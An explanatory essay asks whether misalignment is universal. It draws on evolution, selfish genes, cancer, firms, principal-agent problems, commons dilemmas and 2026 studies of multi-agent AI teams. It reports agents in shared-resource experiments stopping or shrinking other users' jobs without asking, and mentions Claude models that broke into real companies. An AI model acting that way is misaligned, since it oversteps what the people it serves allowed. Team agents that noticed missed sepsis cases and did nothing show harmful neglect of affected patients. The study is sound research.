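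*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a written debate on this question between Jacob Cannell and someone who uses the name TekhneMakre. Cannell counts selection as an optimiser because it keeps pushing the mix of genes in one direction, towards higher fitness. TekhneMakre began by calling people misaligned with evolution but gave up the word during the debate, because selection doesn't plan and has no preferences about the long run. TekhneMakre proposed two terms instead:

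- An agent is *values-misaligned* with the agent that made it if it tramples on its maker's goals.
- An agent is *selection-misaligned* if a process selected strongly for one thing and the agent pursues another.

On this view, people are selection-misaligned, but they can't be values-misaligned with evolution because evolution isn't an agent. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything.

Conceding that evolution has no goals weakens the claim that every intelligent system is misaligned more than it weakens Soares's warning about AI. The agent that collected useless keys went wrong even though its training process had no goals either. But the universal claim requires an aim that people depart from, and in evolution's case the observer has to supply that aim.

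### Gene, individual or species

People who ascribe an aim to selection disagree about whose success it aims at. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues in terms of the species' success. Measured by copies of their genes, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. For about 10,000 years, people have changed the world mostly to pursue their own goals rather than fitness, and the human population has soared. Cannell infers that any difference between human goals and fitness can't have mattered much. If intelligence tended to separate a species' goals from reproduction, archaeologists should also have found the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped having young.

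The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because there would also be none if intelligence had hardly ever evolved. TekhneMakre argues that the growth in human numbers may be a temporary by-product of pursuing other things, because technology gives people power that helps with nearly any goal. Cannell replies that "temporary" assumes a future collapse, and that only the record so far should count. TekhneMakre answers that the record includes what people say and feel they want.

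Cannell and TekhneMakre are both right, because Cannell's evidence concerns the outcome and TekhneMakre's concerns the goal. A good outcome does not require a shared goal, since the delivery driver who works only for wages also has a good record.

TekhneMakre also denies that selection favours large populations, using an imaginary gene as an example. Its carriers always leave slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. Suppose members of an asexual species each leave 1.1 surviving offspring without the gene. Carriers leave 5% more than non-carriers, so the gene spreads from rare to universal. Once every member carries it, the combined copies lower everyone's reproduction by 20%. Each member then leaves 1.1 × 1.05 × 0.8, or about 0.92 offspring, and the species shrinks by about 8% a generation.

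A gene that slightly harms its carriers but helps everyone would disappear. So if selection has an aim, it looks more like raising a gene's share of the population than raising the total number of copies. Cannell replies that species compete too, and a gene that destroys its species disappears with it. TekhneMakre thinks this matters little because most of the selection that shaped humans took place among genes within a population.

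### Contraception and the choice of aim

Suppose a couple use condoms because they don't want a child, and they never have one. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on which aim we judge their behavior against.

| Reference aim | Is there a gap? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The couple's own wish to have no children | No | None |
| A parent's wish for grandchildren | Yes | Divergent goal |
| Each partner's inclusive fitness | Yes, unless they help relatives enough to make up for it | Divergent goal |
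| A large human population | Hardly any so far | None to speak of |
| The mixture of desires that selection left in people | Little or none | None, if the couple are weighing those desires as people always have |

The argument depends on the inclusive-fitness row. The couple pursue their goal competently, and more knowledge or skill would only help them avoid pregnancy more reliably. If fitness were somebody's aim, avoiding pregnancy would be a clear case of a divergent goal.

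Other cases involving contraception belong under the other headings. A couple who want a child but put it off because they think they can easily conceive at 50 have a false belief. A couple who forget a pill and conceive have made an execution error by their own standards, though the error raises their fitness. For nearly everyone who uses contraception, a smaller share of their genes in the next generation is a side effect.

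Drift would require a change in what people want, and Sotala thinks there has been little. Selection gave people separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, among others. Long before modern contraception, people limited their families by infanticide and neglect. Sotala quotes an anthropology book which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children in this way. Foragers generally want fewer children than farmers do, because children are a burden to foragers but useful workers on a farm. Most people still want children, and in one 2022 survey only 22% had none and wanted none.

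The critic of the moth example accepted that the old desires remain, but argued that they now lead to far fewer births, which is what mismatch means. Sotala agreed that a goal may keep operating after its consequences have changed, but replied that the human record doesn't support the separate conclusion that we should expect behaviour to become almost unrecognisable.

The argument is weakest where it moves from people to all intelligent systems. Soares, Cannell and Sotala draw different forecasts about AI from the same evolutionary history. Soares expects a powerful AI to relate to human values much as people relate to fitness. Cannell expects a large population of AI systems to be fairly well aligned on the whole even if many individual systems are not, but grants that the comparison fails if one system suddenly takes over the world. Sotala suspects that an AI trained steadily towards one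 thing might hold to it better than people do, because natural selection kept changing what it favoured in people.

We can't tell from one evolutionary history which of these forecasts is right, but it does show that a process can select strongly for a result without producing a mind that seeks it. That is a good reason not to take alignment for granted. However, unlike natural selection, a designer can look ahead, inspect the product and change the method.

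### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

Biology has examples of conflict that don't depend on attributing goals to evolution. In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) describe stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of the other genes in the same body, even when this harms the organism. In most sexual species, an animal carries two copies of each gene, and each copy has an equal chance of going into a given egg or sperm. A *driving gene* biases this process in its own favor. Some produce a poison that kills sperm and an antidote that stays inside the cells carrying the gene, so most of the surviving sperm carry it.

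Suppose a driving gene is rare, so that each carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. If the population is stable, an average animal leaves two offspring. The number of copies in the next generation for each copy in this one is then

2 × chance of passing the gene on × (1 − cost to the carrier)

| Gene | Chance of passing it on | Cost to the carrier | New copies per old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
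| Ordinary and harmless | 50% | None | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Harmful, with fair transmission | 50% | 20% | 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Driving | 90% | 20% | 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 |
| Driving in males only | 90% in males, 50% in females | 20% | 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 |

An ordinary gene with a 20% cost would lose a fifth of its copies every generation. The driving gene instead becomes 44% more common each generation, and about 38 times as common after ten. In *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, Madgwick and Wolf (2021) show that a driving gene can spread if (1 + *e*)(1 − *s*) is greater than 1, where *e* is its transmission advantage and *s* is its cost. A gene passed on 90% of the time instead of 50% has an *e* of 0.8, so it would spread at any cost below about 44%. Many poison-and-antidote drivers work only in males, according to *Selfish migrants*, but the last row shows that such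 a gene can still spread.

The gene spreads more slowly as it becomes common, because an animal with two copies always passes one on anyway. If two copies do no more harm than one, the gene eventually reaches the whole population. Every animal then suffers the 20% loss, and no copy has an advantage over any other. The harm can go beyond a few lost sperm. *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive* (Bradshaw, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) found that stalk-eyed flies with a driving X chromosome were less able to make ATP, the molecule that powers their cells, and ate more to compensate. The likely cause is harmful mutations that have built up on that chromosome.

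Driving genes also create selection for genes that stop them. A mutant that makes the antidote without the poison is safe from the driver and avoids the loss of fitness the poison causes, so it can spread. Genes elsewhere in the genome can also switch the driver off. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes the resulting arms races. Drivers don't always lose, and Madgwick and Wolf cite a driver in fruit flies that has lasted over a million years and another in mice that has lasted over two million.

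These genes and the rest of the genome promote different outcomes, but a divergence like this has to be shown for each gene separately. Most genetic elements spread by making their carriers fitter, as *Selfish migrants* notes. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026) argues that driving genes are more common than biologists used to think, but far from all genes are driving genes. Ågren and Clark explain that selfish elements spread where organisms reproduce sexually and mate with others. In an asexual lineage, such an element can't spread into other lineages through mating, and lineages without it should do better.

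Whether a driving gene counts as misaligned also depends on whose aim is the reference. Scientists are studying artificial driving genes to control pests. *Can CRISPR gene drive work in pest and beneficial haplodiploid species?* models one that starts at one copy in a thousand and lowers its carrier's fitness by 20%. If a driving gene wipes out the mosquitoes that carry it, it harms the mosquitoes but does what its designers wanted.

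### Cancer

A similar conflict can arise between the cells of one body. Most cells stop dividing, or die, when the body needs them to. Cancer begins when mutations weaken the controls on division and death in one line of cells. Cells that divide faster or survive longer than their neighbours leave more descendants, so selection operates inside the patient. One cell can become about a billion after thirty doublings.

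Unlike a driving gene, an ordinary cancer doesn't pass to the patient's children. It usually dies with the patient, and selection starts again with the next cancer. A cancer can adapt to a particular body or drug, but it lacks the million-year history that the driver in fruit flies and the body's own defenses have. Okasha lists programmed cell death among the mechanisms that evolved to suppress conflict between cells.

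If the body's health is the reference aim, cancer shows how several causes of misalignment can follow one another. The first mutation may be a copying mistake, which resembles an execution error. Later generations of cells change in ways that resemble drift from normal cell behaviour, and the resulting tumour resembles a system with a divergent goal. These comparisons hold literally only if cells can have goals.

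### Goals or only goal-like effects?

Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, quote and partly accept the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth's complaint that genes "do not 'want' anything". They defend talk of what genes are "trying" to do as a way to find hypotheses, which biologists should then check with mathematical models. Gardner (2019) says that people find many logical problems much easier when restated in terms of agents with goals. This is a good reason to talk as if genes had goals, but it doesn't show that genes have goals.

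Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test of whether something is a candidate for having goals: whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce if moved to a random place within its normal surroundings. A human gene fails because it depends on its exact position in a larger system. Many cells, most organisms and even honeybee colonies pass. A cancer cell that spreads to another organ and grows there seems to pass easily, which makes it a better candidate than an ordinary gene but does not prove that it has a goal.

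Okasha describes a stricter test, which comes from experiments on rats. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food is pursuing a goal only if it stops pressing once the food has lost its value. A driving gene fails this test. After it has spread to the whole population, there are no rivals left for its poison to kill, but the cells go on producing it. In the terms used earlier for programs in a small grid, the gene is a device that reacts in a fixed way, not an agent with a goal. It can be very harmful without having a divergent goal in the strict sense.

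Whole organisms are better candidates, but biologists can sensibly treat an organism as one agent only if its traits mostly serve the same end, which Okasha calls *unity of purpose*. A fly whose X chromosome kills its Y-bearing sperm partly lacks this unity, as does an ant infected with a liver fluke. The ant forages normally, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass, where it may be eaten by a sheep, the fluke's next host. It would be a mistake to interpret all of the ant's behavior as serving a single goal.

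Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, and that people remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict. If so, finding one selfish gene in an animal doesn't show that the animal as a whole is misaligned with anything. Okasha's main point is that biologists can usually explain an animal's behaviour as if it had a single goal because its body suppresses most internal conflict. This also counts against the universal claim, since those explanations would usually fail if conflict were as common as the claim requires.

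## The argument from firms, states and other groups

People who think misalignment is everywhere commonly cite companies and governments, because the people in them certainly have goals, whereas biologists disagree about whether a gene can have one. The goals of people in a company also often conflict.

O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* compares corporations to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that makes paperclips until it has used up the world's resources. "We have already created a race of paperclip maximizers," O'Reilly writes. act65's *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* (2025) argues that companies' pursuit of profit has diverged from the public good. Its examples include tobacco companies that misled people for decades about the dangers of smoking and drug companies that marketed addictive painkillers as safe.

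*Aligned to Whom* starts from similar facts but reaches the opposite conclusion, that capitalism is one of the most precisely aligned systems people have ever built, and that it is aligned with the owners of capital. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled eleven million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, the clean-up added nearly two billion dollars to America's GDP. The statistic was sound, because GDP measures output, which includes clean-up work.

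These two essays hardly disagree about what companies do, but one takes the public's interests as the reference aim and the other takes the owners'. A tobacco company that hides the dangers of smoking, for example, serves owners who want profit and harms the public. Neither essay shows that all companies are misaligned with the public, and both mention cases where the two aims coincide, such as a company that profits from installing chargers for electric cars, or mill owners who wanted sewers because cholera could kill them too.

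The 2008 financial crisis, which act65 also cites, doesn't fit either account as well. Banks took reckless risks that harmed the public, but many of them also lost their own shareholders large sums. *Aligned to Whom* relies on the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay on the duty of business to increase its profits. But Friedman was arguing about what executives *ought* to do, which suggests that not all of them were already doing it.

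### Hidden actions and hidden information

Owners can't assume that their managers will serve them. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, which LaCroix applies to AI. It arises when the agent (here, the manager) has other interests and knows something the principal (the owner) doesn't.

In a *hidden action* problem, the principal can't see what the agent does. Suppose a successful delivery is worth £200 to the health office. A careful courier succeeds 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, but being careful takes effort that the courier values at £20. Care is worth 0.3 × £200, or £60, to the office, so both sides could gain from it. But on a flat wage the courier is £20 better off being careless, and when a delivery fails, the office can't tell whether she was careless or unlucky.

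The office could pay a bonus for each success. The bonus has to be more than about £67, because the courier's care raises her chance of getting it by only 30 percentage points. One careful trip in ten will still fail and earn her no bonus, and most people want extra pay for taking that sort of risk. If the office could watch the courier, it would only need to pay her slightly more than £20 for being careful.

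*Hidden information* can prevent a mutually beneficial deal before any work starts. Suppose an office wants to hire a van, and half the vans available are reliable. The office values a trip at £100 with a reliable van and £40 with an unreliable one. Owners of reliable vans can earn £80 a trip elsewhere, and owners of unreliable vans can earn £30. The office can't tell the vans apart, so it won't pay more than the average value of £70. Owners of reliable vans turn this down, which leaves the office with only unreliable vans, even though it and the owner of a reliable van would both have gained from a price of £90.

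These are clear cases of divergent goals. The careless courier and the owner who conceals a bad van are both competently pursuing their own interests, and telling them more about what the office wants wouldn't change that. But it would help a great deal if the office knew more about the courier and the van, so a test of whether better information closes the gap has to specify who receives it.

The principal-agent model assumes that the agent's interests differ from the principal's, so it can't prove that they always do. For example, a courier who would feel terrible about spoiling vaccines may handle them carefully even on a flat wage. The model is better evidence that alignment within a firm takes work, since shareholders rely on directors, who rely on managers, who rely on staff, and any of them may have different interests.

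### Paying for one thing and hoping for another

Sometimes the principal creates the problem. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of organisations that reward behaviour they don't want. Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for their research. Orphanages are supposed to find homes for children, but a director's budget and prestige may depend on how many children stay.

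Kerr also compared American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War, they went home when they had won. In Vietnam, they went home at the end of a fixed tour, whether or not they were winning, so a soldier who wanted to get home had more reason to avoid danger than to win. Soldiers in both wars could have had the same goal of getting home, but the army had changed what they needed to do to achieve it.

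Better rewards may not be enough to produce the desired behaviour. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that later management researchers reduced Kerr's advice to incentive pay, and came to treat measuring and rewarding a behaviour as enough to obtain it.

Goal displacement looks similar but works differently. In 1940, Robert Merton described how officials can come to value rules for their own sake. Suppose the health office requires a signature before anyone removes vaccines from the store, to prevent theft. Years later, a flood cuts off everyone who is allowed to sign, and the clerk keeps the vaccines locked up until they expire, leaving the village with none.

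The office could find out which problem it has by changing the rewards. If the clerk was only afraid of losing her job, she should release the vaccines once the office promises not to punish her, and the office has Kerr's problem. If she still insists on the signature, and understands that the office wants her to go ahead, the rule has probably become a goal in itself for her, which would mean that her goal has drifted and is now a divergent one.

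Some people treat this tendency as a law. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* cites "Pournelle's Iron Law" to argue that an organisation set up to solve a problem acquires an interest in prolonging it. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, asks whether abolishing the fire department would reduce the number of fires, which it obviously wouldn't. Firefighters may have an interest in fires occurring, but that interest doesn't have to become a goal, let alone outweigh every other goal in the organisation.

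### Ten boats

A group can also do badly when its members want nothing unusual and make no mistakes. Suppose ten people each own a fishing boat on the same lake. One more trip earns the owner 5 but reduces everyone's later catch, so all ten owners, including that one, lose 1 each. The owner gains 4 overall, while the group as a whole loses 5.

| | The other nine stay in | The other nine go out |
|---|---|---|
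| This owner stays in | 0 | −9 |
| This owner goes out | +4 | −5 |

Each owner is 4 better off going out to fish, whatever the others do. If they all go, each earns 5 and loses 10, so the group ends up 50 worse off than if they had all stayed in. They can know this in advance and still go out, and being better at fishing might only make them empty the lake sooner.

A levy of 9 per trip would solve the problem by making each owner pay for the harm to the other nine. The trip would then cost the owner 5 overall, the same as it costs the group. Someone who owned all ten boats wouldn't need the levy.

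No owner's goal is at fault if the reference aim is that owner's own living. If the aim is the fleet's total income, every owner gives the others too little weight. Let w be the weight an owner gives to another owner's loss, compared with 1 for their own. The trip is worth making if 4 − 9w is above zero, so owners will go out even if they care about each of the others 40% as much as about themselves. That is more than most people care about their business rivals, and nobody hired the owners to look after the fleet. Under DeepMind's scheme, this would be a structural risk.

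In other cases the members aren't rivals. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine AI agents choosing between services, where at most eight requests could succeed. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, and in others each agent received a different one. For two models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the groups' results differed greatly. Agents with the same input tend to make the same choice, like drivers who all take the same detour and block it.

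### Nine copies of one model

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. None of the nine had a conflicting goal.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which alone would bring the average to $1,080.

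Srinivasan and colleagues ran most versions about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer who had tested only single agents could not have predicted these gaps.

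The main explanation seems to be *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix it when they noticed. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours statistically, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it also knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced what it identified.

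The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one programmer the authority to fix any safety problem, whoever had caused it. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

When an agent notices that its team's program is missing sick patients and does nothing, the fault is probably more in how the team divided responsibility than in what its members wanted. The agent may seem as indifferent as the courier who drives over a weak bridge, but the same model usually acts when the whole job is its own. In a team, it may think that another agent is dealing with the problem, or that it has no permission to touch another agent's code. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, and the Claude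 models that broke into real companies show what can happen when agents don't.

The comparison also uses the single agent's balance between safety and cost as its standard. The teams' programs missed more cases but were generally cheaper. Most people would prefer the single agent's balance, since missed patients die, but the instructions didn't say whether safety or cost came first.

### One agent for each person

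Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people in *Worse Together*, a case closer to the boats. They built 77 scenarios in which several users share a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In some runs one agent, the coordinator, served every user, and in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible score.

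| What the users shared | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

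Much of the loss had causes other than the agents' competing loyalties. With the computing budget, the larger teams lost more to inactivity and waste than to overuse. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and spending on jobs that never finished was closely associated with low scores. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which Opus 5 agents never did. Although most users would resent this interference, the groups where it happened usually scored higher than other groups in the same scenario.

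In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's working context by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then honoured the request, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule. An agent that orders the wrong meal because it hasn't seen a message has a false belief.

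The coordinator also had an unfair advantage, because it saw every user's request. At the clinic, when each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents scored 93% and its coordinator scored 97%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the scores were 57% and 93%. Opus 5's separate agents trailed its coordinator by at least 12 points in both cases, so missing information can't explain every gap. More specific instructions raised their overall clinic score to 95%, well above the coordinator's, even though each agent still worked for a different patient.

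### Is a system's purpose what it does?

So far the reference aim has belonged to an owner, a user or the public. People also say that an organisation has failed at *its own* purpose. The management consultant Stafford Beer famously said that the purpose of a system is what it does. Quality Digest quotes his advice that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024) concludes from this that "the machine is never broken".

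If Beer's maxim is true by definition, no system can be misaligned with its purpose.

In 2025 Scott Alexander criticized the maxim on Astral Codex Ten by applying it literally. The purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital is trying to cure everyone and falls short because cancer is hard to cure, and the buses exist to carry people and emit carbon dioxide as a side effect. The maxim doesn't distinguish a system's goal from its failures or side effects, so it also implies that an army that loses a war was trying to lose.

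The opposite standard, which takes an organisation's stated intentions as its purpose and counts any shortfall as misalignment, is no better. Under it, the hospital would be misaligned until it cured everyone, and so would nearly every other organisation, because nearly all of them promise more than they achieve.

Defenders of the maxim usually mean only that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has another purpose that it is achieving. Alexander accepts this but thinks people should say it in those words, because the slogan makes a possible explanation sound like the only one. One reader replied that Beer spent a career listening to clients defend failing systems by repeating what the systems were for. The slogan is a good answer to those clients. Beer seems to have known its limits. He joked that the railway's purpose was to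 discourage him from travelling by train, since he lived forty miles from a mainline station, and he accepted that it is the observer who ascribes a purpose to a system.

### What would show a group's aim?

Alexander suggests judging a claim about a group's purpose by how well it predicts what the group will attempt. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which often fails to keep Israeli spies out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who thinks the agency is trying to keep them out will still correctly expect it to question staff and intercept messages, a prediction that its results alone would not support.

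A group's response to alternatives is also useful evidence of its aims. If New York could buy electric buses that carried as many people for the same money, it presumably wouldn't object to losing the carbon dioxide, so the emissions aren't its aim. Internal records can help too. If a tobacco company's files show that its managers knew smoking was deadly, the managers can't blame the harm on a false belief.

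These tests are harder to apply to a group than to a person. A courier who refuses a short, safe detour probably cares little about the bridge. But a company may fail to adopt a cheap remedy because nobody has the authority to adopt it, as in the AI teams that had no safety lead. An investigator should first check that someone in the group knows about the remedy and is free to choose it.

It also matters which group the investigator has in mind. One of Alexander's readers argued that a government's real purpose must be to raise house prices, since they keep rising. But the country may have a housing office that pursues its stated aim quite well and makes homes slightly cheaper, while planning rules, environmental campaigns and homeowners make them much more expensive.

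Some groups have no single aim. For example, Ann, Ben and Cara might own a firm together and disagree about how to use its profits.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Expand | Pay dividends | Raise wages |
| Ben | Pay dividends | Raise wages | Expand |
| Cara | Raise wages | Expand | Pay dividends |

Two of the three owners prefer expansion to dividends, two prefer dividends to higher wages, and two prefer higher wages to expansion. Whichever option the firm chooses, a majority would prefer another, so no decision could avoid the charge that the firm is misaligned with its owners.

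### Measuring disagreement

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* avoids the search for a group's aim by measuring how much its members disagree. Its score is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals on a particular subject. If six of ten villagers want a road and four want a clinic, and they can't have both, the score is

(2 × 6 × 4) / (10 × 9) = about 0.53

The full version allows goals to conflict partly and takes account of how much each member cares. In one example, a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation software score 0.09 on groceries, where everyone benefits from a quick, convenient order. They score 0.42 on household goods, because the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases and the software is meant to encourage them. The average is 0.26. The researchers chose the conflict levels and weights themselves, so the example illustrates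 the calculation but doesn't measure how far real shops and customers disagree.

On this measure, misalignment comes in degrees and varies by subject, and a group whose members all have compatible goals scores zero. But the score doesn't show whose goal is wrong. A gang that agrees on a robbery scores zero, and one honest member would raise its score. The measure also isn't weighted by power, so a tobacco company counts for no more than a single smoker.

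The score also doesn't predict how well a group will do. The nine copies of Mythos Preview shared one goal and would score zero, yet their programs missed far more sepsis cases than a single copy's did. The ten boat owners make the same trips and lose the same 50 however their goals are described, but the description can change their score. They score zero if each one's goal is "earn a living from the lake", because identical goals count as fully compatible in the model. If their goals are "earn a living for Ann", "earn a living for Ben" and so on, the score depends on how much the researcher thinks those goals conflict.
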